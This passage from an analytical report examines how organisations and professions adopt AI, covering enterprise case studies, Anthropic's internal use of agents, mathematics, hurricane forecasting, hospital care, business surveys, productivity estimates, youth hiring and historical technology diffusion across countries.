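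Homemade tools need maintenance, however, and the people who build them may not have time for it. The operations director of a large law firm planned to build a recruitment dashboard but gave up after working out what it would involve. Enthusiasts can also create work for other people. One sent the IT team seven pages of instructions written by Claude, which presumably took much longer to read than to produce.

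The third was reorganising around AI. Some companies gave one employee responsibility for a whole process. Others moved people to work that AI could not do, such as judging how to handle a sale. At one law firm, AI began drafting some documents, work that junior lawyers traditionally learn from. The firm now has junior and senior lawyers review the AI's drafts together so that the juniors still develop their judgement.

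Interviewees often described these reorganisations as the most valuable uses of AI. Tools that helped people make slides or look up figures were easy to introduce but usually brought little benefit. An operations director at a hotel services company said this was because individual employees have no authority to change how the work is done. An employee who writes a report in half the time still has to send it to the same three people for approval.

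This link between reorganisation and value could partly reflect reverse causation, since a firm is more likely to rebuild a department around a tool that already looks promising. A manager who has rebuilt a department also has good reason to call it a success. Interviews can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What the companies gained, and what got in the way

The interviews covered almost 300 uses of AI. Huxiu and AI Founders give these shares by outcome.

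| Main result | Share of uses |
|---|---|
| More output or better quality | 55% |
| Lower costs | 19% |
| Benefits to employees themselves | 7% |
| No business value so far | 19% |

The last group includes the roughly 5% of all uses in which checking the AI's work took up the time it had saved. Each use counts equally in the table, whether it is a slide-making assistant or a rebuilt department, so the table does not show where most of the money came from.

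Some gains may also be missing because employees hid them. One executive found that staff would not say how much time AI saved them, since they wanted to keep the ten hours a week it saved for walking their dogs. Those employees are better off, but their firm's output per paid hour hasn't changed.

The most common obstacle was having too much AI output to check (49 mentions). Staff resistance had 43 mentions and the need for expert review and testing had 42, while regulation had only four. The count for regulation is probably low because the companies were all Claude customers. A bank whose lawyers had forbidden Claude would not have been included, and a customer would not mention a use that the rules had kept it from considering.

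Evidence from outside the sample suggests that legal risk matters more than that. In *AI's anti-change agents*, Peck (2026) reports that banks are holding back partly because they might have to pay if an AI agent bought something a customer didn't want. Rob Hornby, who helps run the consulting firm AlixPartners, said that anyone who might be liable "is just stopping the activity". His firm sells advice on this kind of change, so he has an interest in describing it as difficult.

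Anthropic has an interest too. In its filing to go public, it named resistance to change within organisations as an obstacle to its growth, and a study that urges disappointed customers to reorganise puts the responsibility on them rather than on Claude. Still, the company published the unflattering finding that nearly a fifth of the uses had produced no business value.

Independent research also suggests that a company's organisation affects how much it gains from AI. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) used 460 million job records to track AI specialists as they moved between more than 16,000 American companies from 2010 to 2023. Firms became more productive when they hired specialists from companies that had few layers of management and experimented quickly. Hiring from other companies brought little benefit. Specialists from the flatter, faster companies had presumably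 learned how to fit AI into a business as well as how to build it. However, most of the data predate generative AI and the study is about specialists, so it is weaker evidence about office workers using chatbots.

### Who uses ChatGPT at work

OpenAI's records cover many more organisations in less depth. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that an organisation buys and manages for its staff. Total use, measured in output tokens (the fragments of words that a model produces), grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026.

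About half of the growth came from organisations that were already customers in June 2025, whose use grew roughly fourfold. If total use in June was 100, it was 700 by March, with 400 from existing customers and 300 from new ones. Existing customers' intensity of use rose quickly, though probably by less than fourfold, because token counts also rise when newer models write longer answers to the same questions.

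Six months after organisations adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, their early-career workers were sending many more messages than senior employees, and marketing staff were sending more than executives. The heaviest users therefore tended to have the least power to change procedures. The most common uses were writing, communicating and summarising information, all of which one person can do without changing anyone else's job. Most of these organisations were probably still at the stage of individual experiments.

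Among American public companies, ChatGPT Enterprise customers were larger and more valuable than other firms, and spent more on research and administration relative to their size. Such firms can more easily afford to retrain staff and redesign procedures, so early adoption may widen their existing lead. The comparison is imperfect because some of the other firms may use a rival product.

Three of the five researchers work for OpenAI and the other two were paid contractors. OpenAI benefits if growth looks rapid, but the study does not claim that this use raised anyone's profits.

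### Anthropic as its own test case

Anthropic has reorganised around AI much more than most of its customers have. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) draws on staff records, calendars, internal messages and logs of AI agents' activity. It also draws on interviews with 17 employees, according to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026). Agents began working more hours than employees in March 2026 and were working six times as many by August.

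Programmers submitted five times as many pieces of code as they had six months earlier. Sales staff each closed more deals, and the company processed more contracts. Wilmers and colleagues found that individual employees produced more as they took up new AI tools, so the gains did not come only from hiring better people. However, employees may have taken up a tool just when they had a project that suited it.

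Human attention came to limit what the agents could do. In *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that agents spent 80% of a typical working session waiting for a person to reply. Non-technical employees would have needed about half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees responded by building tools to keep track of agents, and the share of their Claude sessions spent on this kind of work rose from 10% to 22%.

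Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs very little, unlike an idle employee, so 80% waiting time is not necessarily wasteful. The six-to-one ratio is also hard to interpret, because an agent's hour may produce something valuable or a draft that nobody uses.

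Jobs changed along with the tools. One team wrote short texts for the company's website, including the greetings users see, until AI took over in spring 2026. The team then moved to writing instructions and tests for Claude. Among employees who had been there at least a year, monthly moves between departments were 50% more common in 2026 than in 2025. The median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, partly because the company had grown.

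Anthropic also hired fewer beginners, with junior staff falling from 27% of technical hires to 9%. That makes sense if agents can do much of what beginners did, but it could eventually leave the company short of people who can check the agents' work. In an earlier Anthropic study, some of its engineers already worried about losing the deeper skills they needed to review code.

Few other companies could change this quickly. Anthropic makes the tools, employs people who are unusually keen on them, and sells software and services that need no factory. It was founded in 2021, so it had few old systems or habits to replace, like the younger French cotton mills of 1806. Anthropic also has a strong commercial reason to present itself as a preview of other workplaces. Its experience is better evidence of what becomes scarce once agents do much of the work than of how soon a typical firm will reach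 that point.

### Mathematics

Mathematics has been one of the fastest professions to change. By late November 2026, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). This figure measures adoption, and a disclosed contribution might be a whole proof or help with one step. Some authors may also not have disclosed what AI did.

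Only about a year earlier, the time spent checking AI output had cancelled out much of the benefit. In interviews with professionals that Anthropic published in late 2025, one mathematician said that work took about as long with AI as without it, including the time spent verifying the output. Since then the models have become much better at mathematics, and they can also write proofs in Lean for a computer to check, so nobody has to read the whole proof of the Riemann hypothesis. People still need to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they meant, but this usually involves far less reading.

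Mathematicians faced few practical obstacles to adopting AI. They work with text and symbols, and many can choose how to do their research. They can put a paper online without a regulator's permission. If a proof is wrong, the author is embarrassed but nobody gets hurt. A mathematician can therefore go from trying a new model to relying on it within weeks.

AI was also starting to affect careers. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% thought their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of results produced by AI, so opinion may have become gloomier since.

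The survey measured expectations, and worried people may have been more likely to respond. Universities also employ mathematicians to teach, and usually hire once a year, so the number of jobs could change much more slowly than the way mathematicians find proofs.

### Hurricane forecasting

Hurricane forecasters gained a lot from AI with almost no reorganisation. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center already compared several computer models before issuing an official forecast, and in June 2025 they began using AI models too. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model forecasts three days ahead about as accurately as earlier models did two days ahead.

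The forecasters did not have to trust the new AI model from the start, because the older models kept running and forecasters could give the new one less weight if it put a storm in an unlikely place. They also found out quickly how good it was, because they could see within days which forecasts of a storm were right. The model could learn from decades of existing digital weather records.

Hurricane centres are an exception to the pattern in *Working with AI*, where the uses that changed the organisation most were often the most valuable. A hurricane centre's main product is a prediction, so a better prediction improves the product directly. For most firms, a prediction or a draft is only one step towards what they sell.

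The official forecasts may not yet make full use of the AI model. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), Michael Lowry found that up to 6 September of the 2026 season, the model had predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts, by as much as 30% five days ahead, and their strength about as well. Forecasters might have done better by following the model more closely, but they could not have known that it would stay ahead, and the comparison covers a limited number of storms from part of one season.

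An extra day of warning also helps only if local officials order an evacuation and people have transport and somewhere to go.

### Hospital care

AI can already outperform general physicians at diagnosing difficult cases from written records, but hospital care has changed much less than mathematics. During a patient's five-day hospital stay for pneumonia, doctors might spend two hours reading records, making decisions and writing notes. Even if AI did all of that work instantly, the patient would still need antibiotics, oxygen and nursing for about as long. The doctors could see more patients, but the hospital could not admit many more without extra beds and nurses.

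Better decisions could shorten some hospital stays, for example by identifying the right antibiotic sooner. To find out whether they do, researchers have to compare many patients over months or years. Patients differ, and most recover from pneumonia anyway, so a doctor cannot tell from one recovery whether the software's advice was good. A mistake can also kill someone, so hospitals can't simply try a system to see whether it works.

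In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. It was the first AI system allowed to make a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. Approval took time partly because the manufacturer first had to test the system on 900 patients at ten clinics, and the authorisation covered only screening for this disease.

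Medical AI devices can go several years after approval without coming into routine use. In *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, Wu and colleagues (2023) searched 11 billion American insurance claims from January 2018 to June 2023. More than 500 medical AI devices had been approved by then, but only two types had appeared in more than 10,000 claims: one for assessing coronary artery disease and one for detecting diabetic eye disease. The count misses devices without their own billing codes, and it ends before most of the recent progress in AI.

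After a medical AI device is approved, somebody has to pay for it, connect it to the hospital's records and decide who is responsible for its errors. Doctors, managers, insurers and lawyers may each be able to delay or stop the project. In mathematics, one person can often make all of these decisions.

Software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes has spread quickly. In August 2024 Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, announced that it was making such software available to doctors at 40 hospitals and more than 600 medical offices. Doctors can correct the draft at once because they have just heard the conversation. They still make the diagnosis themselves, and the hospital needs no new building or machinery to use the software.

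### Why some fields moved in months

The table compares the main activities in the three fields.

| | Mathematics | Hurricane forecasting | Hospital care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information needed | Text and symbols | Digital weather data | Records, examinations and samples |
| How people check a result | By reading it or with a proof checker | Against the storm, within days | By following many patients, often for months or years |
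| Who must agree to use AI | Often one researcher | The forecasting agency | Often regulators, the hospital and whoever pays |
| Physical work that remains | Almost none | Evacuation and protection of buildings | Most treatment and nursing |

The features in the table tend to occur together, so three fields are not enough to show how much each one matters separately. Other cases add a little evidence. Law firms work mostly with text and have no machinery to replace, and lawyers can usually draft contracts with AI without a regulator's approval. But only an experienced lawyer can tell whether a clause will cause trouble in five years, so having information in digital form is not enough for fast change if the results are still hard to check. Privacy rules can also slow the use of AI in work with text, as they probably do for medical secretaries.

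Making AI's work quick and easy to check seems particularly important because it can reduce other obstacles. A government agency was able to adopt AI quickly for hurricane forecasts, where mistakes can kill people, because it could check the model against each storm within days. Regulators could approve medical systems faster if trials produced clear results sooner. Easier checking also takes less human attention, which had become the limiting factor at Anthropic.

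Physical plant is a harder obstacle to overcome. Manufacturers often had to wait for new buildings before they could get the full benefit of unit drive, whereas a mathematician needs no new building to use AI. Most office work is like mathematics in this respect, which is a good reason to expect it to change faster than factories did. But an office may still have an old database and slow approvals, as the imaginary insurer did.

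## Surveys and official statistics on firms, sectors and jobs

Statistical offices survey large samples of businesses to find out how many ordinary firms use AI, which case studies of early adopters can't show. The US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. In November 2025, 17.3% of businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks, and by early October 2026 the share was 24.6%, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the results by the consultant Kent Applied.

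Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six surveys up to 4 October and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 27.9% of those with 50 to 99 and 21.1% of those with five to nine. The rate was slightly higher, at 23.3%, among firms with fewer than five employees, perhaps because an owner who does the paperwork alone can decide to use AI without anyone else's approval.

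The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports the share of businesses using AI in each sector in early May, when the national share was just under 20%. In information, which includes publishing, software and telecommunications, 39.7% of businesses used AI. The share was 33.9% in finance and insurance and about 14% in retailing.

In early October, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, slightly above the national average, although hospital treatment has changed little. The survey counts businesses, so a doctor's office with note-taking software counts as much as a whole hospital. Nursing and residential homes used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care.

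In the European Union, 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier and 7.7% in 2021, according to Eurostat figures in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The OECD's figure was almost the same, at 20.2%, as Hazan notes, and within Europe 52% of large firms used AI but only 17% of small ones. Sectors rank in a similar order to those in the United States. More than 60% of information and communication companies used AI, as did 40% of professional and scientific ones, according to the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu.

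AI adoption seems to have jumped again in 2026. In Germany it rose from 26% to 37% of firms, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports a rise of 17 percentage points in one year. In Finnish publishing, content production and ICT services, 96% of firms already used AI, so any further change there has to come almost entirely from firms using it more intensively.

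### Why the surveys disagree

Finnish firms are not necessarily twice as likely as American ones to use AI, because the two surveys measure different things.

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI in "producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that about 10% said yes by late 2025. The Bureau then began asking about AI use in "any of its business functions", and the share jumped to about 18%. The new question counts, for example, a bakery that uses ChatGPT only to write advertisements, which the old question should have excluded. Joining the two series in one chart would make this change in wording look like a surge in adoption.

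The Bureau changed the question again in October 2026, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order. The next two surveys gave national rates of 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

Eurostat asks whoever is in charge of IT about a list of eight technologies, including speech recognition, image recognition and autonomous robots. A list reminds people of technologies they might not think of as AI. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) estimated that about 34% of American firms would have counted as AI users in early 2025 under Eurostat's method, twice the rate the Census Bureau found later that year with its broader question. The estimate is rough because it is projected from the relationship in Europe between using AI in production and using it for anything. The difference in firm size does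 not explain the discrepancy, because a similar gap remains among American firms with at least ten employees.

Results also depend on whether researchers count firms or the people who work in them. Imagine nine cafés with ten employees each and a bank with 910. If only the bank uses AI, adoption is 10% of firms but 91% when weighted by employment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that adoption in the Census data for the winter of 2025–26 was 18% of firms, or 32% when weighted by employment. Neither measure shows how many of a firm's employees use AI.

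Surveys of senior executives give much higher rates. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. Bick and colleagues suspect that this kind of survey includes too many large firms. They also note that the executives first answered questions about their own use of AI, which may have affected their answers about their firms. In Germany, *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026), from the trade association Bitkom, put adoption at 57%, 20 percentage points above the official figure for the same year.

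Payment records don't rely on people's memories, but they may cover only one company's customers. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that 55.9% of businesses in transaction data from Ramp, which sells payment cards and expense software, were paying for AI in September 2026. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes the same figure as more than half of "all businesses", but Ramp's customers are probably more interested in new software than the average plumber or restaurant is.

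Intensity of use matters more for AI's effects than these adoption rates. European Central Bank research, summarised in PYMNTS's *Only 7% of EU Companies Considered ‘Intensive’ AI Users*, found that 70% of surveyed euro-area firms used AI but only 7% used it intensively. In the study by Yotzov and colleagues, executives themselves used AI for an average of just 1.5 hours a week.

### The gap between the United States and Europe

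*Mind the Gap* is the most careful comparison of American and European AI adoption so far. Bick and colleagues asked workers in the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands the same questions. They surveyed about 5,000 people per country in May and June 2025 and about 3,000 per country in January and February 2026. The respondents came from a commercial online panel, and the researchers weighted the answers to match each country's workforce. People who join online panels may use AI more than others, but this probably affects all seven countries, so the differences between countries are more reliable than the adoption rates themselves. For data on firms, the researchers used the Eurostat and Census surveys.

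| | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Workers using generative AI for their job, early 2026 | 43% | 32% |
| Share of work hours spent using it, early 2026 | 5.2% | About half the US share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands; less than a third in Germany, France and Italy |
| Share of work hours saved, by workers' own estimates | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services, early 2025 | 7% | 4% |

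The European figures for workers cover the six countries surveyed, and the figure for firms covers the EU. Among the European workers, adoption was highest in Britain, at 36%, and lowest in Italy, at 26%. The gap with the United States widened between the two survey rounds, as adoption rose by 3.6 percentage points there and by only 0.1 to 1.1 points in Germany, France and Italy. Price is unlikely to explain the gap, since a ChatGPT subscription costs about the same in the United States and Europe, and the basic version is free.

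Part of the gap exists because Americans do different jobs. Suppose that in two countries 60% of office workers and 20% of everyone else use AI. If office workers make up 60% of the workforce in one country and 40% in the other, overall adoption is 44% in the first and 36% in the second, even though adoption within each kind of job is the same. Bick and colleagues did a more detailed version of this calculation, using education, age, sex, occupation, industry and size of workplace.

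On average, differences in the mix of workers and firms accounted for 6.1 points of a 10.9-point gap, or about 55%. Occupation, industry and workplace size mattered about twice as much as age, education and sex. The share explained varied widely by country, from all of the gap in Sweden to none of it in Britain.

To explain the rest, the researchers looked at management. They asked workers whether their employer rewarded individual performance, promoted people for performance rather than length of service, and dealt with workers who consistently performed badly. A worker whose answers scored one standard deviation higher was 9.6 percentage points more likely to use AI, and American employers had the highest average score. British official data from 2023 show a similar pattern. In the worst-managed tenth of firms, 2% used AI, compared with 20% in the best-managed tenth.

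Managers of this kind seem to increase AI use mainly by encouraging workers to use it and providing the tools. Among workers whose employers provided neither tools nor training, 47% used AI if their employer encouraged it and 10% if not. Training made no measurable difference after the researchers controlled for encouragement and tools. When they added encouragement to the earlier calculation, it accounted for more than 95% of the gap with the United States in five of the six European countries, and for 67% in Britain.

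That result probably exaggerates what encouragement can do. Managers are more likely to encourage a tool that their staff already use and like, and workers who use AI are more likely to notice the encouragement. Encouraging AI is also so close to adopting it that the result does little to explain why American employers are keener. Still, the result fits with "Americans Do IT Better", which linked similar personnel practices to American firms' success with computers.

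### AI in the productivity figures

Workers' estimates of the time they save imply that AI raised labour productivity by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points more in the United States than in the six European countries, if they used the saved time to produce more. Bick and colleagues also compared AI adoption in 2025 with official data on growth in output per worker across industries in 29 European countries, after removing the average differences between countries and between industries. Where adoption was 10 percentage points higher, output per worker grew by a total of 2.2 to 5.2 percentage points more from 2022 to 2024.

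They found no such link for 2015 to 2019, before generative AI was widely used, which makes it less likely that the industries that adopted AI had always grown faster. For the United States, they compared each industry with its own pre-pandemic trend. An extra 10 points of adoption among workers was associated with 2.9 points of additional growth between late 2022 and the third quarter of 2025.

The American estimate is too large to be the effect of AI alone. If AI alone raised an industry's output per worker by 2.9% when ten more workers in every hundred started using it, each new user must have become about 29% more productive. Yet American users said that AI saved them only 6.1% of their working time. Reorganisation could add to that, but probably not enough to make the gain nearly five times as large so soon. More likely, industries that use a lot of AI also grew for other reasons after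 2022, or growing industries had more money to spend on it. Bick and colleagues say that they have not established causation. The European estimate is also fragile, because the upper figure of 5.2 points falls to 2.2 when they leave out industries with extreme productivity growth.

*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a paper for the association of European chambers of commerce, also found a positive link between AI adoption and labour productivity. The link was strongest for image recognition and process automation. Factories used both before ChatGPT existed, so this is weak evidence about the chatbots and agents behind most of the recent excitement.

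National figures suggest that AI has not had a big effect on productivity so far. Hazan cites a St. Louis Fed estimate that American labour productivity rose about 1.9 percentage points more than its 2015–19 trend in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, or about 0.7 points a year. The 2.3% time savings that workers report would be enough to account for all of this extra growth. But AI may not have caused all of it, because some employees spend the time they save on themselves, for example by walking their dogs, and the pandemic also changed much about how Americans work.

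Between 1995 and 2025, output per hour grew by 85% in the United States and 29% in the euro area. AI may be widening this gap, but most of it opened before ChatGPT was released.

Economists disagree about how much of recent American growth to credit to AI. Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs's chief economist, said in early 2026 that AI investment had added "basically zero" to growth in 2025. He was referring to spending on AI equipment, much of which America imports, and imports do not count towards GDP. His statement has little bearing on whether people who use AI get more done.

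At the other end, Hazan cites Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, who attribute about half of American labour productivity growth from 2017 to 2024 to software and AI-related capital. That category includes payroll systems and other ordinary software, and most of the period came before ChatGPT. The calculation also uses growth accounting, whose results depend strongly on assumptions about returns, as the earlier estimates for computers showed.

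Neither side can settle the dispute with current data. Government revisions eventually added 1.9 percentage points to estimated productivity growth for 1996, about as much as the whole excess now in dispute. The accounts could also be understating the gain because they miss some investment, which is the cause of the J-curve.

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The same executives expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three. There is some reason to doubt such forecasts. According to TechInformed, a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis found that by late 2025 businesses predicted their near-term use of AI quite accurately, but that early adopters' reasons for using AI did not consistently match what later happened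 in their industries.

### Jobs, especially for the young

Total employment shows no clear effect of AI either. Bick and colleagues found no robust link between an industry's AI adoption and its employment growth in Europe or the United States. When the Census Bureau asked businesses in the winter of 2025–26 how AI had affected their headcount over the previous six months, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change, according to Tabarrok. These are percentages of firms, so a shop that hired one person counts as much as a company that cut a thousand jobs.

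Young workers are the main exception. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University found a 13% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI. In *No Widespread Displacement...* (2026), they reported that employment in this group was 19% below that of its peers. They used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, and compared jobs within the same firm so that a firm's general troubles would not distort the result. One would expect the gap to grow as AI improved if AI were responsible, but a long hiring slump could also have widened it.

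Danish evidence points the other way. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations about their chatbot use and linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. Using data up to 2024, they found no significant effect in any of the occupations and ruled out average changes of more than about 1%. This study has an advantage over the American one because it measures whether people used AI, not only whether their jobs were exposed to it.

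The two results do not necessarily conflict. The Danish workers already had jobs when they answered the survey, and a firm can hire fewer graduates without affecting its existing staff. The Danish data also cover workers of all ages, so a severe problem for people in their early twenties might barely change the average for an occupation. In addition, the data stop almost two years before the latest American study.

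According to the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026), permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations than elsewhere since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Job openings for new graduates can fall sharply with little effect on headcount because each year's young recruits are a small share of a company's staff. Consider a company with 1,000 employees that hires 80 people a year to replace leavers, half of them young. If it cuts its hiring of young people by a quarter, it hires 30 of them instead of 40, and its headcount falls by only 1% in the first year.

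Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, such as construction and kitchen work. A weak economy is a simpler explanation for a decline across such different jobs, although AI could still have made it worse in some offices.

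### Other explanations for the fall in hiring

Interest rates are the hardest alternative explanation to rule out in the United States. The Federal Reserve began raising its main rate from near zero in March 2022, and the rate passed 5% in 2023. ChatGPT came out between those dates, so a fall in hiring that began around then could have either cause. Software companies are particularly sensitive to interest rates, because investors often fund them for years before they make a profit. They also employ many people in exposed jobs, and many of these companies had hired unusually heavily during the pandemic.

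The business cycle affects young people more than others even without AI. Employers who are unsure about next year usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which most hurts people looking for a first job.

Some work had also moved abroad before generative AI arrived. Programming, customer support and bookkeeping are among the jobs most exposed to AI, but they are also easy to do from another country, and the pandemic gave many managers practice in running remote teams. If an American bank moved its junior bookkeeping to Poland in 2021 and then hired fewer graduates every year, US figures would show a decline in an exposed occupation even though AI had not caused it.

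Researchers can remove some of these influences. Comparing jobs within one firm removes anything that affects the whole firm equally, such as poor sales. This comparison does not help if higher interest rates lead the firm to drop a long software project but keep its sales staff. Comparing young and older workers in the same occupation removes a general fall in demand for that occupation, but not the effect of firms' habit of cutting junior hiring first. Timing can help identify work that moved abroad early, since the decline should have started before ChatGPT's release. Timing is less useful for identifying the effect of interest rates, which rose at almost the same time as AI spread.

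The best test would compare hiring at similar firms before and after some of them began using AI heavily. This requires records of each employer's actual AI use, linked to its payroll. The Danish researchers had roughly this kind of data, but only up to 2024, when AI agents could not yet finish long tasks. The Stanford figures are recent enough to include agents, but workers in them are grouped by exposure to AI, so we cannot tell whether the employers that hired fewer young people were the ones using it.

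## How technologies spread between countries, and how AI is spreading

Most surveys of AI use in firms and jobs come from rich countries. For the rest of the world, the best evidence is the long record of how earlier technologies spread, along with AI companies' estimates from their own usage logs.

### Two centuries of late arrivals

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Hobijn studied the spread of 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, across 166 countries. They estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, on average, but the lag varied widely. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788. A 2008 draft of the paper, which put the average lag at 47 years, estimates that the United States adopted steam and motor ships in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

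They inferred these dates from how each country's use of a technology grew. A graph of shipping tonnage, adjusted for national income, usually climbs steeply at first and then flattens. If Nigeria's line is still steep when the American line is nearly flat, Nigeria probably started later, and the model estimates how much later. This works only if the line bends the same way in every country and the records cover the early years. The method gave plausible and precise dates for 836 of the 1,278 country-technology pairs with enough data.

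Countries adopted newer technologies sooner after their invention. If one technology was invented ten years after another, the lag before countries adopted it was 4.3 years shorter on average. The trend was about as strong before 1950 as after, so neither computers nor post-war trade can have started it.

Some countries also went from adopting technologies late to adopting them early. Japan was as late with steamships as Latin America was, but it adopted technologies invented in the 20th century sooner than most rich countries. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan often adopted technologies invented before 1950 later than sub-Saharan Africa did, yet they adopted newer ones about as quickly as rich countries. These changes coincided with rapid economic growth, though the dates alone don't show which caused which.

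A country can adopt a technology and still make little use of it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) therefore estimates both how late 25 technologies reached 139 countries and how intensively each country used them. When a country's use of a technology is plotted over time, a later arrival shifts the curve to the right, while lower intensity keeps the whole curve lower, even after it flattens. The average lag was 42 years, ranging from 130 years for spinning machines to six for the internet. The average country used technologies at 47% of the intensity of 17 "Western" countries, a group that includes Japan. This figure is an income-adjusted index from the model, so it does not mean that the average country had 47% as many machines.

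The two measures moved in opposite directions. Comin and Mestieri's trend lines imply these typical values:

| | Technology invented in 1820 | Technology invented in 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Lag in Western countries | 37 years | 11 years |
| Lag elsewhere | 79 years | 14 years |
| Intensity of use elsewhere (Western = 100) | 55 | 25 |

The gap between Western countries and the rest in when technologies arrived almost closed, while the gap in how intensively they were used widened. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. In Comin and Mestieri's model, changes in the spread of technology account for about three quarters of that increase. Slow arrival contributed most in the 19th century, and less intensive use contributed most in the 20th.

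The trend in intensity holds under several changes to the method, including a different assumption about how demand for technology rises with income. The timing is less certain, because intensity may have dropped once, for technologies invented after about 1860, instead of falling steadily. The study also doesn't address why poorer countries used new technologies less. Taxes, a lack of credit, bad roads and interest groups that oppose a technology could all produce the same pattern.

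*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, an earlier paper by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, seems to conflict with this finding. They found that countries' use of a typical technology converges by about 4% a year, which would halve the differences in roughly 17 years. Both findings can be true, because poor countries gradually catch up in their use of a given technology, such as the telephone, but each newer technology leaves them with a larger gap to close. They also found that countries rank in much the same order from one technology to the next, so a country that was slow to adopt telephones was probably slow to adopt tractors too.

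### Has the gap in intensity started to close?

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo's *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* repeats Comin and Mestieri's analysis with newer technologies, including solar power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network. For technologies invented before 1990, the gap between rich and developing economies in intensity of use still widened. For mobile networks the gap disappeared, with developing economies reaching 110% of the rich countries' level for 2G, 98% for 3G and 135% for 4G. In its *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency where all three researchers work, calls this a dramatic reversal.

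The evidence for a reversal is weak. The network data count everyone within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone or can afford to go online. Coverage also can't exceed 100% of the population, so countries that build networks late are bound to catch up on this measure. For mobile phones and the internet, which are better precedents for AI than network coverage, Fink and colleagues still estimate an average intensity of only 43 to 44% of the rich countries' level.

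### Estimates of AI use around the world

ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022, according to WIPO, whereas the telegraph and the car took about four decades to spread around the world. People could use ChatGPT on the phones, computers and networks they already had. Countries therefore differ mostly in how many people use AI and how much they do with it.

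Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in each period. The 2025 figures below are from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), and the second-quarter 2026 figures are from the Chinese news site ifeng's *Microsoft report: global working-age AI adoption reaches 18.8%* (2026). The "Global North" and "Global South" are roughly the richer and poorer countries.

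| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| North divided by South | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

Over the whole period, the share of people using AI grew by 26% in the North and 24% in the South, relative to its starting level in each, so the ratio between them hardly changed. Microsoft stresses that the gap is widening and that adoption in the North grew more than twice as fast in early 2026. Both claims are true in percentage points, but the North started from a much higher level. At its recent pace, the South would need four or five years to reach the North's current level.

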